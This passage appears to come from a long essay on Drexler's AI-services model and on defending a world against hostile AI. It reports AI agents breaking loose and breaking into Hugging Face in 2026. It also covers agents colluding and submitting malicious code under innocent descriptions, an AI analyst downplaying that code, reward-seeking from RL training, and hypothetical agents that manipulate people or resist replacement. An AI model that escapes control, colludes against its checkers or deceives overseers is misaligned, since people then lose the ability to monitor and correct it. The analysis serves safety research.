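Drexler includes the service of creating new services, so that the collection can grow beyond a fixed set of translators, chip designers and drivers. This work is also divided into bounded jobs. When a client wants something that no existing system can do, some services work out what the client means, ask questions and suggest designs. Others train a new system or combine old ones, then test, monitor and upgrade the result.

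Drexler argues that general intelligence is an open-ended ability to develop new abilities. A collection of services that can always produce a missing one has that ability, even if no single service does. The "C" in CAIS, which stands for "comprehensive", is therefore effectively equivalent to the "G" in AGI, he says. The collection counts as AGI if the term is defined only by what AI can do, but it never will if AGI has to be a single agent.

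Some safety researchers assumed that a large enough collection of intelligent systems would behave like one big agent. They drew on a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which shows that an agent whose choices meet certain consistency conditions acts as though it were maximising the expected value of a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to every outcome. Drexler replies that this implies very little about ambition, since a system that never acts meets the conditions, and so does one that values all outcomes equally. The theorem also concerns a single agent. There is no standard way to add up the utilities of several agents, and game theory includes many cases in which rational players reach a result that all of them like less than another possible one.

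The two models also differ in practice. A client can ask one service for a plan and a competing service to find its faults, but with a unified agent, the client has only the agent's own assessment of its plan. This advantage disappears if the competing services collude, so the services model relies on the second premise as well as the first.

### One design job, done two ways

Drexler works through the example of engineering design. Suppose a hospital wants a ventilation system that can stop an engineered virus.

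A unified agent given the goal of stopping infections would itself question the staff, model the hospital, invent a design and persuade the managers to pay for it. If its goal had no time limit, it might also understate the price, resist replacement by a newer system, or discourage the hospital from admitting infectious patients. Bostrom had warned that a system with powerful abilities to model the world, plan and communicate with people might recruit those people as unwitting tools. Drexler expects great demand for design systems with all three abilities.

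In Drexler's version, different services do different parts of the work. One talks with the staff and produces a rough description from their words and sketches. Another turns that description into technical specifications and asks the staff about anything unclear. A group of services then generates candidate designs, simulates them and scores them against the specifications and against unstated constraints, such as not letting the patients get too cold. Useful designs go into a shared library for later projects. Separate services compare the best design with competing proposals before anyone builds it, and experience with the finished system helps developers improve the design services. In practice the work would be divided further, because the methods for designing filters have little in common with those for designing control circuits.

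No component has the job of reducing infections in the world or improving itself. A component that spent effort on either would do its own job more slowly, so developers would tend to select against it. Drexler also denies that this arrangement is more complicated than the agent, because human engineers divide their work in much the same way. He writes that "hiding requirements in a black box does not make them go away," since an agent would have to perform the same steps internally.

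The way developers score advice can also give a service a reason to manipulate the people it advises. Suppose an expensive design would prevent 100 infections a year and a cheap one 60, but the hospital's managers are 30 per cent likely to accept the expensive design and 90 per cent likely to accept the cheap one. If the service is scored on infections prevented, recommending the expensive design earns it 30 on average and recommending the cheap one 54. It can raise either figure by hiding the design's drawbacks from the managers. Drexler would instead score each design by what it would achieve if the hospital built it. The scores are then 100 and 60 whatever the managers think, so the service gains nothing by manipulating them.

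The ventilation system could still fail if the simulation is wrong or the staff asked for the wrong thing. But a faulty filter is an ordinary engineering failure, and it won't resist being replaced.

### What the defenders gain

Drexler's model makes it easier to believe the first premise of the hope, that powerful AI can serve people without becoming the threat. Finding flaws in software, repairing them, spotting new diseases and designing vaccines can all be bounded jobs. Defenders could do all of them at a superhuman level without owning any system with plans of its own. Scott Alexander (2019), in *Book Review*, imagines services that notice rogue agents, work out how to get rid of them and invent weapons to fight them. Bengio's later Scientist AI, which predicts events but has no goals, would fit into such a collection.

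Drexler also expects the services to arrive before an agent that can improve itself without limit. The services grow out of the ordinary automation of research, while most researchers in 2019 thought such an agent would need conceptual breakthroughs. His picture of a prepared world depends on this order, which would make strong AI available for defence before a dangerous agent exists.

Drexler does not claim that the services themselves are safe, and one section of his report is titled "The AI-services model brings ample risks". Criminals and armies could use the services, and companies could use them to make more addictive products. A group of services might also start to behave like an agent without anyone intending it. He gives the example of a system with internet access and the objective of maximising the flow of money into certain accounts. It might bet that a share price will fall,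 and then make it fall by manipulating the news or crashing a power grid.

The services could also help somebody build a dangerous agent on purpose. Drexler thinks people will probably build AGI agents unless somebody actively prevents it, because so many want to realise the dream, and he sees no bright line between safe services and unsafe agents. The length of the defenders' lead is therefore uncertain. The better the services are at creating new AI systems, the sooner a reckless client can order an agent. Defenders could rebuild a great deal of software in ten years, but having the services first would hardly help them if the lead lasted only a week.

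### Do unified agents offer anything extra?

Drexler's boldest claim is that AGI agents "offer no compelling value". He argues that people want AI to drive cars, prove theorems or disarm opponents, and that services can do all of these things, so nobody has a practical reason to take on the extra danger of an agent. If he is wrong, competition will push companies and armies towards agents, and defenders who stay with services may be outmatched.

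Drexler expects people to use many agents, such as self-driving cars, and counts them as services when their tasks are bounded and their software is stable. But he thinks there is no need for a single, self-modifying agent with general abilities and open-ended goals.

Ngo agrees that AI services may replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before anyone builds a single superhuman AGI. A system could learn from court documents to imitate a lawyer, for example, without understanding the law as a lawyer does. But he thinks Drexler's services would be hard to make safe one by one if they are powerful, and hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent if they are weak.

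Ngo's own essay illustrates the problem with weak services. While writing it, he had to keep in mind, and keep revising, an overall impression of Drexler's ideas that he had built up from conversations and reading. He can't see how one service would understand the ideas while another wrote the essay. He objects to making people specify, or even understand, what every module does and how it connects to the others, because connections that a system learns for itself usually work better. He doesn't object to modules themselves, since the brain has specialised parts too. But people use the same mental faculties for most of their tasks, and if many services need similar faculties, merging them may be more efficient.

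The other side of the dilemma concerns the service that directs all the others. To combine them for any new task, it would need broad knowledge, superhuman planning and enough time to complete long projects, which would make it very close to a unified agent. Ngo guesses that Drexler would divide this overseer into bounded services too, which would return them to the question of how well such a division can compete. Ngo also describes how a company might gradually end up with a similar agent. Once its chief executive can no longer improve on the AI's advice, the owners have little reason to keep a human in the job, and they might give the combined system a goal like "maximise shareholder value". Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats.

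In his report, Drexler answers the objection that services would be weak by arguing that hard tasks have parts which are best learned separately. A self-driving car that learns only from driving may rarely encounter a child running after a ball, though this is common in playgrounds. It would do better with a component that has learned about people in many settings. The components can still be closely integrated. This is a good reason to expect capable systems to have internal structure, but a weaker reason to expect that people will be able to see that structure, test its parts and replace them, which is what makes the services model safer.

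Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, expected modular services to arrive first and integrated systems to replace them later. Modular methods need less data and computing power, so they work sooner. Once developers have enough of both, they can train one system end to end, from the raw input to the final output, and it usually does better. This had already happened with vision and language. Drexler told him that unified agents only seem flexible because people hide the machinery in a box and forget that it must still be there. The history of machine learning supports Shah on this point. End-to-end systems also contain complicated machinery, but their developers did not have to design it.

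Shah also distinguished between a system that is integrated and one that has long-term goals. An integrated system might still do one bounded job and stop. For defence, whether a system has long-term goals matters more than whether it is integrated. A defender can use an opaque program that finds software flaws, as long as it stops when it has found them. The drawback is that nobody can inspect its parts for signs of trouble.

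Gwern Branwen, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that agents will beat tool AIs on both commercial value and intelligence. Tool AIs only supply information, and people decide what to do with it. But people seldom want information for its own sake. They would rather be driven somewhere than be given directions. A person who checks every answer also slows the whole process. If a human supervisor causes half the delay in a trading system, even an infinitely fast program can only make the system twice as fast. Checking also becomes less valuable as the AI improves. In computer-assisted chess, human judgement helped for some years, but eventually the people were mostly contributing mistakes.

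Branwen argues that acting makes a system more intelligent because it helps the system learn. An agent can choose which examples to study, how long to work on a problem and which experiment to run next. A medical trial that adapts to early results can often finish with far fewer patients than one with a fixed plan. Branwen adds a simple proof that agents can't be worse than tools. An agent can always choose to only answer questions, so it can do whatever a tool does and sometimes more.

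The proof assumes that the agent has learned when to do nothing, which is what people are unsure about. Much of what Branwen counts as agency also fits Drexler's model. Choosing training examples and searching for better network designs are bounded research tasks, and Drexler lists similar ones among his services. A system can make thousands of such choices without having goals in the outside world. The commercial argument is harder to answer. Drexler replies that people can hand over fast, tactical actions while keeping control of strategy, but a customer who wants to hand over a whole chore may not care about the difference.

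Alexander expected that if services were less effective than a unified agent, there would eventually be pressure to build the agent, and he did not understand why Drexler disagreed. He also asked about jobs with few past examples, such as planning a defence against nuclear attack. People rely on common sense for these, which they get from knowing a little about thousands of subjects. Drexler answers that a system with a broad model of the world, able to reason across subjects and learn as it goes, could still be providing a service. That may be true, but we then learn little about how the system works from calling it a service. Ngo complains, with some justification, that Drexler has replaced a vague idea of AGI with a vague idea of a service.

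### What developers built instead

Within a few years, AI developers had moved away from building a separate system for each task. They now train a foundation model, a single large model trained on a huge range of material, and then adapt it to particular jobs. This can be much cheaper. If training a capable system from scratch cost $1 billion per task, automating a thousand tasks would cost $1 trillion. If a general model cost $10 billion and each adaptation $1 million, the same tasks would cost $11 billion. These figures are invented, but any large gap of this kind favours the general model.

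When each task needs its own system, automation spreads gradually and people can see it coming. A general model can instead gain hundreds of abilities at about the same time, including those an attacker wants, so defenders may have less time to use strong services to prepare before anyone can build a strong agent. Many services are also built on the same foundation model, so a hidden flaw in that model may turn up both in a service that writes code and in the one that checks it.

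Drexler revisited his report in 2023, after the release of GPT-4. He thought the abstract model still fitted the facts, although the technology looked nothing like what he had expected. He had imagined specialised systems for specialised jobs, but a single language model could translate, summarise, write programs and answer medical questions. He thought this supported part of his argument, because developers could easily adapt a general model to a focused role. Most uses of GPT-4 were ordinary services.

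But Drexler also acknowledged that language models suggested general agents were easier to build than he had thought, and he now thought their development likely. The models showed that a single system could have very broad abilities, which significantly weakened his argument that a unified agent would be too complicated, though he did not think this evidence decisive. He also pointed out a danger that his reasoning about goals had not covered. A language model may have no goals of its own and still play the part of an agent that does, including a murderous one, if somebody prompts it to. He still knew of no persuasive argument that powerful unified agents were more valuable than equally capable groups of task-focused ones, and he expected the main threat to come from irresponsible, power-hungry or malicious people.

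By 2026 companies were selling general agents to the public. Fortune reported in December that OpenAI had opened its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month. Dots can browse the web, send email and buy things through the accounts a user connects, and can do so on their own initiative. They compete with Meta's Muse. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts in a month and a half. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website of a book on the dangers of AI, explains that the laboratories are trying to make their AIs act as agents because customers want it.

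These products are strong evidence for Branwen's commercial argument, since customers evidently value one assistant that can do many things without instructions at every step. They are weaker evidence against Drexler's narrower claim, because an assistant that books flights and answers email need not modify itself or pursue a goal that never ends. In 2023 he expected services that deal with people to become much like well-behaved general agents, but to remain easier to direct, monitor and upgrade because they would be made of several models. Dots and Muse fit that description, at least from the outside. But a company that already sells an assistant with broad abilities and access to people's accounts would need to change little to give it longer projects and vaguer goals.

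The July attack on Hugging Face is harder to reconcile with Drexler's argument. The agents had a bounded job, and by his reasoning they should have had no use for another company's computers and no reason to end their own runs early for one another's benefit. Drexler could reply that the developers had not met his conditions, because they had not done enough to discourage such detours. That may well be true. If so, giving a system a limited job does not limit what it will do, and the safety of a service depends on details of its training that a client can't see.

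### Broad training for narrow jobs

Developers usually train foundation models to act as agents through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, an automatic grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. Drexler stressed that this reward is only a signal for adjusting the system, and the trained system need not have reward as a goal. Researchers can now test experimentally whether systems adopt that goal anyway.

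Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring what makes some traits become more common during this kind of training. For a fixed amount of computing power, it predicts that more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. If a model trains on a thousand kinds of task, for example, a trick that works on only one of them gets stronger only when that task comes up, about once in a thousand attempts. A habit of working out what the grader rewards, and then supplying it, can get stronger on every attempt.

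*Physics of RL* reaches a similar result with a deliberately simple model. Even if reward-seeking is very rare at the start, it can win if training is varied enough. The boundary between winning and losing is nearly a straight line on a log-log plot, so each time reward-seeking starts out ten times rarer, multiplying the variety by a roughly constant factor compensates.

Drexler's argument about the racing car and the bus assumes that developers optimise a system for one job. Today they optimise a general model for thousands of jobs and then assign it one. Training will preserve and strengthen a habit that is useful across all those jobs, though it may remove abilities that are useful in none of them. A model used to check software for flaws could therefore retain a habit of seeking high grades, and would then be reliable only where the grader could tell good work from bad. Even if it had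 no goal beyond its score on the present task, it would be poor protection against an attacker that had learned to deceive the grader.

The experimental evidence on whether reinforcement learning makes models seek reward is still mixed. Earlier in 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of its reinforcement learning. They taught each version that its grader preferred one thing and that somebody else, such as its users, preferred another. Later versions more often did what the grader preferred. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The two models were trained differently, so both results could be correct. The difference suggests that developers may be able to avoid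 reward-seeking if they can find out what causes it.

Drexler's report contains one possible remedy, distillation, which means training a small model to reproduce only some of what a large one can do. Developers could distil a specialist from a broadly trained model, penalise it for wasted effort and test it thoroughly before release. They would have to check that it had not copied the large model's unwanted behaviour along with its skills. A program that looks for flaws in software could probably lose most of its general knowledge and still do its job. But a system that guards against a hostile AGI has to anticipate whatever that AGI might try, so losing that knowledge would make it much less useful.

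## Drexler's case that a prepared world can contain hostile AI

Drexler expects somebody to build a dangerous agent eventually, even if services can do everything people want from AI. He thinks the world could survive it by using those services to prepare. The idea predates his work on AI, and he first proposed it as a defence against microscopic machines in *Engines of Creation* (1986), the book that made nanotechnology widely known.

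### Active shields

In the book, Drexler warns about replicators, microscopic machines that build copies of themselves. In his example, each replicator takes a thousand seconds to make a copy, so their number keeps doubling and one becomes more than 68 billion in ten hours. Freitas's *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* quotes Drexler's warning that artificial "bacteria" could spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". Drexler thought they could easily be too tough, small and fast to stop, "at least if we make no preparation".

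Drexler proposed preparing an "active shield", a force of tiny machines that would patrol the environment and destroy dangerous replicators, much as white blood cells destroy bacteria. A shield would have to cope with anything an intelligent enemy might design, and its builders could not wait for a real attack to test it. Drexler suggested that they run both sides of an arms race in the laboratory until the shields won reliably, then put the shields in place before anyone released a dangerous replicator.

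Critics worried about the shield itself. *Nanotechnology Dangers and Defenses* reports an objection by Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, that such an immune system would be dangerous because it might attack the world it was supposed to defend. The shield might also have to copy itself, which is what makes replicators frightening. According to *On the need for self-replicating nanotech assemblers*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil thought defenders would still need self-replicating machines to fight hostile ones. A writer in Nanotechnology Now (2004) called active shields "seemingly suicidal" but was troubled at having no workable alternative to offer.

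Much of this carries over to AI. Software can copy itself faster than any replicator, so a defence designed after the attack starts will probably come too late. Defenders can also rehearse against attacks they invent themselves. But unlike a replicator, which follows a fixed design, a hostile AI can study a shield, look for a gap and pay somebody to widen it, so the shield can't rely on recognising known enemies. Joy's objection also applies, especially if only one AI agent can stop another. Drexler's bounded services are partly a way round this problem.

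### Supercapabilities and superpowers

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom lists six "cognitive superpowers" that might let an AI take control of the world: improving its own intelligence, planning strategy, manipulating people, breaking into computers, developing technology and producing wealth. By his definition, an agent has one of these superpowers only if it is far better at that task than the rest of civilisation combined, so at most one agent can have each superpower at any time.

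Drexler distinguishes "supercapabilities", which are abilities that are enormous by present standards, from "superpowers", which are abilities that are enormous relative to everyone else's. He thinks the two are easy to confuse, although supercapabilities are much more common. A modern frigate could have sunk every ship at Trafalgar, but it cannot dominate today's oceans, because other navies have frigates too.

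Any superintelligent AI will have supercapabilities, but whether it also has superpowers depends on what the rest of the world can do when it appears. An AI that could find a thousand unknown software flaws in an afternoon might cripple most countries if nobody else had anything like it, but it would find very little if defenders had already run an equally good program and fixed the flaws.

Drexler gives reasons to expect the second situation. AI is software, so people who can build one system can run many copies of it and train others of similar ability for different jobs. He also expects many organisations to share in AI research. He therefore finds the familiar picture of a brilliant AI shut in a box, with only humans outside, unrealistic, because there would be more AI capability outside the box than in it.

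But Drexler accepts that an organisation with secret, fast-improving tools could pull far ahead of its competitors, perhaps decisively. Superpowers are still possible under his distinction, but we can't infer them from intelligence alone, and people may be able to prevent them by choosing who has which capabilities, and when. The world's total AI capacity is also a poor measure of its defences if much of that capacity is misaligned or belongs to people who won't help.

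### How to prepare a world

Drexler's main argument has four steps. People can have superintelligent services before anyone has a superintelligent agent. They can use these services to strengthen their defences. While no comparable enemy exists, nobody can oppose the work, so the defences can become very strong. Strong enough defences can constrain the hostile agents that appear later.

The period of unopposed preparation matters most. Drexler assumes that once a civilisation has superintelligent help, it can and will devote enormous resources to its survival. He recommends four measures for using those resources. They are easiest to understand with a particular threat in mind, such as an AI trying to build a million armed drones in secret.

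The defenders would begin with simulated design contests, in which a "red team" of AI systems would invent attacks and a "blue team" would invent ways to stop them. Drexler would make the simulated physics favour the attackers, perhaps by letting their drones fly faster than real drones could, and give the defenders as large an advantage in numbers as they needed. The aim is to find out how many sensors and interceptors it takes to win by a wide margin. To be thorough, the two teams would have to explore roughly everything that physically possible technology could do, at least on paper.

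The world would then build whatever the contests had shown it needed, with equipment and computing power to spare. It would finish before any hostile agent could start building its drones.

Surveillance would be used to estimate the most that each untrustworthy person or machine could physically do. The monitors would need to know, for example, that nobody had the motors, explosives and factory space for a million drones, but they would not need to know what an AI was thinking. Drexler wants these upper limits to be reliable but not so cautious that every toy factory counts as a threat.

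Finally, security forces would act on those estimates before a threat matured. Crude methods might mean closing factories or rationing everyone's materials. Drexler hopes that better design would permit milder methods, perhaps a sensor in each motor factory.

This plan has an advantage over much of today's computer security, because the defenders do not have to outthink the AI during an attack. However clever the AI is, it can't fly drones it was unable to build. Drones suit the plan well, though, because a million of them would be hard to hide. A pathogen could be made in one small laboratory and then copy itself, so the monitors would have to account for individual rooms. An AI that persuades a general to launch missiles needs hardly any equipment. The contests also can't reveal attacks that depend on untested biology or physics, because the simulation would leave them out.

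### Defence without alignment

Drexler says this plan does not depend on solving AGI alignment. The defences are supposed to stop hostile agents whatever those agents want, so nobody has to give them good values. The defenders don't need an aligned agent of their own either, because AI services can design security policies for people to choose from.

Drexler's *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (January 2025) describes how this might work. Competing AI systems propose plans and criticise one another's proposals. People choose a plan, with advice from AI systems that compete to find problems in it. Specialised agents carry out small parts of the plan on fixed budgets and schedules, while other systems monitor the work and report to people.

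In the same essay Drexler calls the alignment of superintelligent entities neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. It is not sufficient because a careless or malicious builder could ignore the method. "Stable AI safety requires stable defense," he writes. That is convincing, but his claim that alignment is unnecessary is harder to accept, because a service that had learned to fool its tests could leave a hole in the defences even if it had no goals. The services would also have to be reliable enough, in combination, to build defences against something at least as clever as they are. This is easier than making a unified agent safe, but it is still a demanding form of the first premise. Drexler also calls further progress in alignment extraordinarily important, because it makes AI more useful and safety will depend on useful AI.

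### Six months' notice

In 2022 Drexler argued online about collusion with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who expects superhuman AI to kill everyone. Yudkowsky was willing to believe that people could stop some relatively weak AGIs from cooperating with each other, but he asked what anyone would do with these systems that would "flip the tables" enough to prevent stronger ones from destroying the world six months later.

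Drexler agreed that this was the key question. He answered that systems Yudkowsky would call weak could still be excellent at engineering design, strategic planning and contests between attackers and defenders. People could use them to develop and install the physical equipment for a stable defence. The defenders would move first, could gather as many physical resources as they liked, and could limit what future adversaries could get. He described this as "reinforcing the table and bolting it to the floor" rather than flipping it. Whatever stronger systems then planned would have little effect.

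Yudkowsky preferred a different use of weak AGI, though he still expected it to fail. He would build a single system that thought only about nanotechnology, with an alarm that went off if it began to think about minds. AI systems that guard against each other have to think about minds and deception all the time, so the alarm would be useless for them. This is a fair objection to a defence that relies on such systems. It applies less to the parts of Drexler's plan that involve making air filters or sensors, since an AI service can design those without thinking about anyone's intentions.

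Another participant believed that weak systems could do enough, but doubted that careful developers would have them in time. This participant estimated that building a defence from bounded systems before somebody careless trained a powerful integrated one would take at least a hundred times the resources going into integrated systems. A third pointed out that Yudkowsky was skipping the many intermediate steps, and the large amount of probably robotic labour, that advanced nanotechnology would require. Drexler would also need that labour to defend the whole world quickly.

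Much of Drexler's case depends on how fast factories can grow. Suppose the world has 1 per cent of the defensive equipment it needs. If the stock doubles every month, the world will have 64 per cent after six months, but if it doubles every year, it will have about 1.4 per cent. Drexler assumes a rate closer to monthly doubling because he expects AI to design the factories as well as the equipment.

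In 2026 the world had a small trial of defenders moving first. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, recall that by March, Anthropic had found that its Mythos model could hack at the level of a nation state. In April it announced Project Glasswing, an attempt to head off a cybersecurity crisis. OpenAI's agents began to break loose in May, and in July they got into Hugging Face. Three months after Anthropic's announcement, the defenders were still not ready, even though software should be among the easiest things to defend at short notice, because a fix can reach millions of machines without anyone building a factory.

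### Defensive stability between rivals

Preparation can go unopposed only if governments don't interfere with each other during it, and Drexler's later essays are mainly about how they might manage this. He now works at RAND Europe, according to *About the Author*, and has published the essays since 2024 in a series called *AI Prospects*. Their central idea is defensive stability, a condition in which every major power can protect itself and none can gain by attacking.

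The obstacle is the security dilemma. When one country arms to protect itself, its neighbours can't be sure of its motives, so they arm too, and everyone ends up less safe. In *Coercive Cooperation* (May 2025), Drexler draws on the political scientist Robert Jervis, who argued in 1978 that the dilemma is worst when attack has the advantage and nobody can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Drexler thinks AI could improve both conditions by helping governments verify what a weapon can do and by producing defensive weapons in enormous quantities.

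Drexler argues that defenders can win by deploying far more than attackers, even when a defensive weapon costs more than the weapon it stops. In *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* (December 2024), he calls the idea of "defense-dominant technologies" misleading because it assumes that attackers and defenders deploy on about the same scale. If stopping a missile costs ten times as much as launching one, a defender with the same resources as the attacker will lose, but a defender with a hundred times the resources will win. Two rivals can both have this advantage if each builds a great deal of defence and very little offence, and can check that the other is doing the same. A commenter under *gradual paths to collective flourishing*, paraphrasing Drexler, says that defensive build-ups were hard to distinguish from offensive ones in the past, and that better verification could change that.

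*Coercive Cooperation* gives rough payoffs for two great powers. If both seek defensive stability, each gets 95. If only one seeks domination, it gains 100 and the other loses 100. If both seek domination, each will gain or lose about 100, and neither knows which. A country that joins such a race with a probability *p* of winning has an expected payoff of 100*p* − 100(1 − *p*). On these figures, racing is better than mutual defence only if *p* is above 97.5 per cent.

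The same figures give each side a reason to cheat, since 100 is more than 95 and a country that cooperates alone loses disastrously. Drexler writes that informed, rational states would cooperate if they had confidence in each other, so his case depends on verification providing that confidence. Working defences would also make cheating less attractive, because a country that cheats can't gain the 100 if it can't conquer its neighbour. Drexler jokes that the small difference between 95 and 100 "may undervalue the joys of crushing an adversary". The difference might be large for a government that wants a lost province back more than it wants wealth.

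Drexler expects governments to keep competing for now, and proposes a "late pivot" in which analysts on both sides quietly prepare plans for cooperation while the race continues. Eventually the dangers of the race become so obvious that leaders look for a way out, and the plans are ready. Weapons companies could support the change, because it would give them defensive systems to build. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, his 2026 overview of the series, he describes the goal as rapid deployment of "verifiably defensive systems at scales that make offense pointless".

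A late pivot leaves the world exposed for a long time. In *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* (May 2025), Drexler predicts the order in which the necessary capabilities will arrive. Provably secure software comes first, followed by better verification, which needs trustworthy software. Enormous productive capacity comes next, then the ability to deploy new systems on a large scale. Overwhelming defences come last because they need everything else. He adds that rapid progress could compress the timetable without changing the order. A hostile agent could act before those defences were in place, and the race that precedes the pivot gives developers a strong incentive to build powerful agents as soon as they can.

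Current strategy is still mostly about winning. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarises a RAND paper that advises the United States to keep its options open on the way to superintelligence, in order to secure both American geopolitical advantage and humanity's survival. A government that followed this strategy would not be aiming for Drexler's pivot but could still make it, because the strategy includes emergency plans for crises and technology for verifying possible agreements.

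One commenter under *how and why to read drexler on ai* complains that an essay of Drexler's consists mostly of big, vague metaphors that explain no mechanisms. This is too harsh a description of his account of verification, which is fairly specific. It is a fairer description of his account of the defences, since he seldom says what the weapons would be or how to stop a particular attack. Drexler replies that any real system would be as complex as other society-wide systems, and that AI will work out the details. That may be true, but until AI has done so, outsiders can't check whether the defences would work.

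### Who would run the defences

In 2019 Drexler described the security services as "impartial" but set aside how to make them so. He admitted that his analysis "necessarily raises more questions than it can explore", including who would enforce the rules, what legal order they would entrench and why powerful governments would agree.

In *Coercive Cooperation*, Drexler illustrates the surveillance involved with the example of an engineered pandemic. Even if nobody could stop one once it began, AI could monitor gene synthesis everywhere and prevent anyone from making the organism. He concludes that advanced AI, "properly positioned, can thwart anything", but immediately concedes that intervention on this scale suggests a dystopia. To be properly positioned, the AI would have to be in every laboratory that could make a pathogen, with the power to stop the people working there. Buterin, in *d/acc*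 (2025), mentions a well-known scenario in which everybody wears a "freedom tag", a successor to the ankle tags that some countries use instead of prison.

Drexler tries to avoid this with "structured transparency", described in *Security without Dystopia* (July 2024). AI systems inside a sealed network would read all the raw data but could report only specific signs of a threat. Human investigators could ask a limited number of questions about a particular case but could not browse the data. Strong evidence of a serious plot would unlock more information, as a subpoena does now, and the most sensitive steps would need approval from several parties. Drexler notes that enemies have accepted partial openness before. The United States and the Soviet Union let each other inspect missile sites and fly over military bases, but limited the frequency of visits and what the cameras could record.

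These rules would stop a police officer from snooping on a neighbour. They would do less to restrain a government that controlled the whole system, because it would already have the raw data and could change what the AI was allowed to report. Sharing the approvals among rival countries would help, but any one of them could then block an urgent investigation. Drexler acknowledges that complexity, reliability and trust become harder problems as such a system grows. Missile inspectors also had the advantage of looking for large objects at known sites.

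Another difficulty, raised by a reader who had watched one of Drexler's talks, is that aggression is hard to define. Trying to overthrow a government clearly counts, but disruptive acts range from destroying the world to inconveniencing one person, and it isn't obvious where to draw the line. Drexler's plan avoids part of this problem by limiting what people and machines can physically do, whatever their intentions. But somebody still has to decide whom to distrust and how much capability is too much. Suppose monitors watch ten million laboratories, factories and data centres, ten of which are secretly preparing an attack. Even if they catch all ten and wrongly flag only one innocent site in a thousand, they will raise about ten thousand false alarms. Some of those sites will belong to foreign armies, which may treat an inspection as an invasion.

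The reader also feared an oligarchy. If only a few people had full access to superintelligent services, everyone else might live under immortal rulers they could not remove. Strong defences could make this worse, because a security system that can defeat a superintelligent attacker can also defeat a popular uprising, if the rulers are allowed to call it a threat. MacAskill and Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), count AI-enabled autocracy among the problems that people can't always leave for future AI to solve. In Drexler's scenario the great powers keep their autonomy, which protects countries from one another but doesn't protect the citizens of a dictatorship from their rulers.

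According to the same reader, Drexler had argued in the talk that nobody would try to take over the world, because they would have to overthrow the government of China, which would come after them first. The reader replied that this argument holds only if the rivals are roughly equal in power. If American engineers secretly invented much better hardware for neural networks, China could steal the software and still be unable to run it. Defence might also require a country to dominate the world for a while, because it might have to spread its own nanomachines everywhere to remove an attacker's from the whole planet.

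The reader's last example was a terrorist group that disguises a self-copying probe as a science project and launches it to Jupiter. To prevent this, the authorities would have to restrict most people's use of powerful services or install autonomous protective systems everywhere. Those systems might amount to the AGI that Drexler hoped to do without.

Drexler has three objections to letting one aligned AGI run the world. People will never agree on a definition of human values, nobody would trust a machine to optimise the future, and powerful countries might attack before the AGI took control. His own proposal best avoids the first problem, because governments that disagree about almost everything could still agree that nobody should release a plague. They would find it harder to agree about disputed territory, since a system that blocks every attack also keeps today's borders in place.

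The prepared world would still face problems of trust and pre-emptive attack. If one country were about to make itself invulnerable, its rivals would have good reason to see this as a bid for domination. Drexler thinks a nuclear power that expected to lose an AI race might strike first, perhaps by exploding a weapon at high altitude to destroy the electronics in its rival's data centres. He therefore wants the great powers to build their defences together and verify them as they go. They would have to agree to this during the arms race, before the defences existed to protect any country that kept its word.

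## Whether AI systems would check one another or collude

Drexler's defences depend at almost every stage on AI systems checking one another, for example by criticising plans or reporting signs of a plot. If these systems cooperated against the people they work for, the defences could fail without any attack from outside. Eliezer Yudkowsky expects them to do this once they are much smarter than people. Drexler thinks engineers can prevent it, mostly by doing things they would want to do anyway.

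### Collusion and shared error

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines AI collusion as unwanted cooperation between AI systems. Such collusion threatens the hope when the systems cooperate to deceive or act against the people who set them to check each other. AI systems could have compatible goals from the start, whereas the members of a price-fixing cartel are rivals who agree to stop competing. For simple systems, it may make no sense to ask whether they intended to collude.

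Shared error can look like collusion from the outside. Suppose one AI designs a vaccine with a dangerous side effect, and a second AI, built on the same foundation model, approves it. The second system may have noticed the side effect and kept quiet, which would be collusion, or it may have made the same error as the first and never noticed. Preventing the two from communicating, or rewarding the second for catching the first, might stop collusion, but neither would fill a gap in what both systems know. A checker with different training helps against both problems.

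Investigators already have trouble telling whether AI systems are checking one another or colluding. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied the July attack on Hugging Face from about 1,300 transcripts, most of them far too long for a person to read. They gave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models behind the attack. The model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. One agent had submitted malicious code under an innocent description, and the AI analyst's summary did not make the malice and deception clear. When the investigators asked a second AI analyst to review the case, it said the first might have overstated the problem, because the other attacking agents had approved the submission. The investigators found no sign that either analyst had lied, but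 they could not rule it out.

### Drexler's conditions

If people can't trust one superintelligent adviser, they could ask other such systems to check its answers. Many safety researchers assumed that the checkers would inevitably join in the deception, and Paul Christiano observed in 2015 that this worry had led people to dismiss otherwise promising ways of controlling AI. Drexler answered this objection in section 20 of his 2019 report, defended his argument online in 2022 and reprinted it in 2025 in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*. He says Marvin Minsky urged him around 1990 to publish the idea.

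Drexler claims only that some arrangements of AI systems would resist collusion, so an example of an arrangement that wouldn't does not refute his claim. He lists six conditions that make collusion easier and six that make it harder, and argues that ordinary engineering favours the second set.

| | Collusion is easier when | Collusion is harder when | Why engineers would choose the harder case anyway |
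|---|---|---|---|
| Number | few systems have to take part | many systems have to take part | competing proposals produce better answers |
| Defectors | the plot works even if some refuse | one refusal ruins it | a variety of critics catches more bad answers |
| Similarity | the systems share histories and goals | histories differ and goals conflict | proposing and criticising are opposed jobs |
| Communication | any system can contact any other | information flows through a few set channels | fewer links mean fewer unwanted dependencies |
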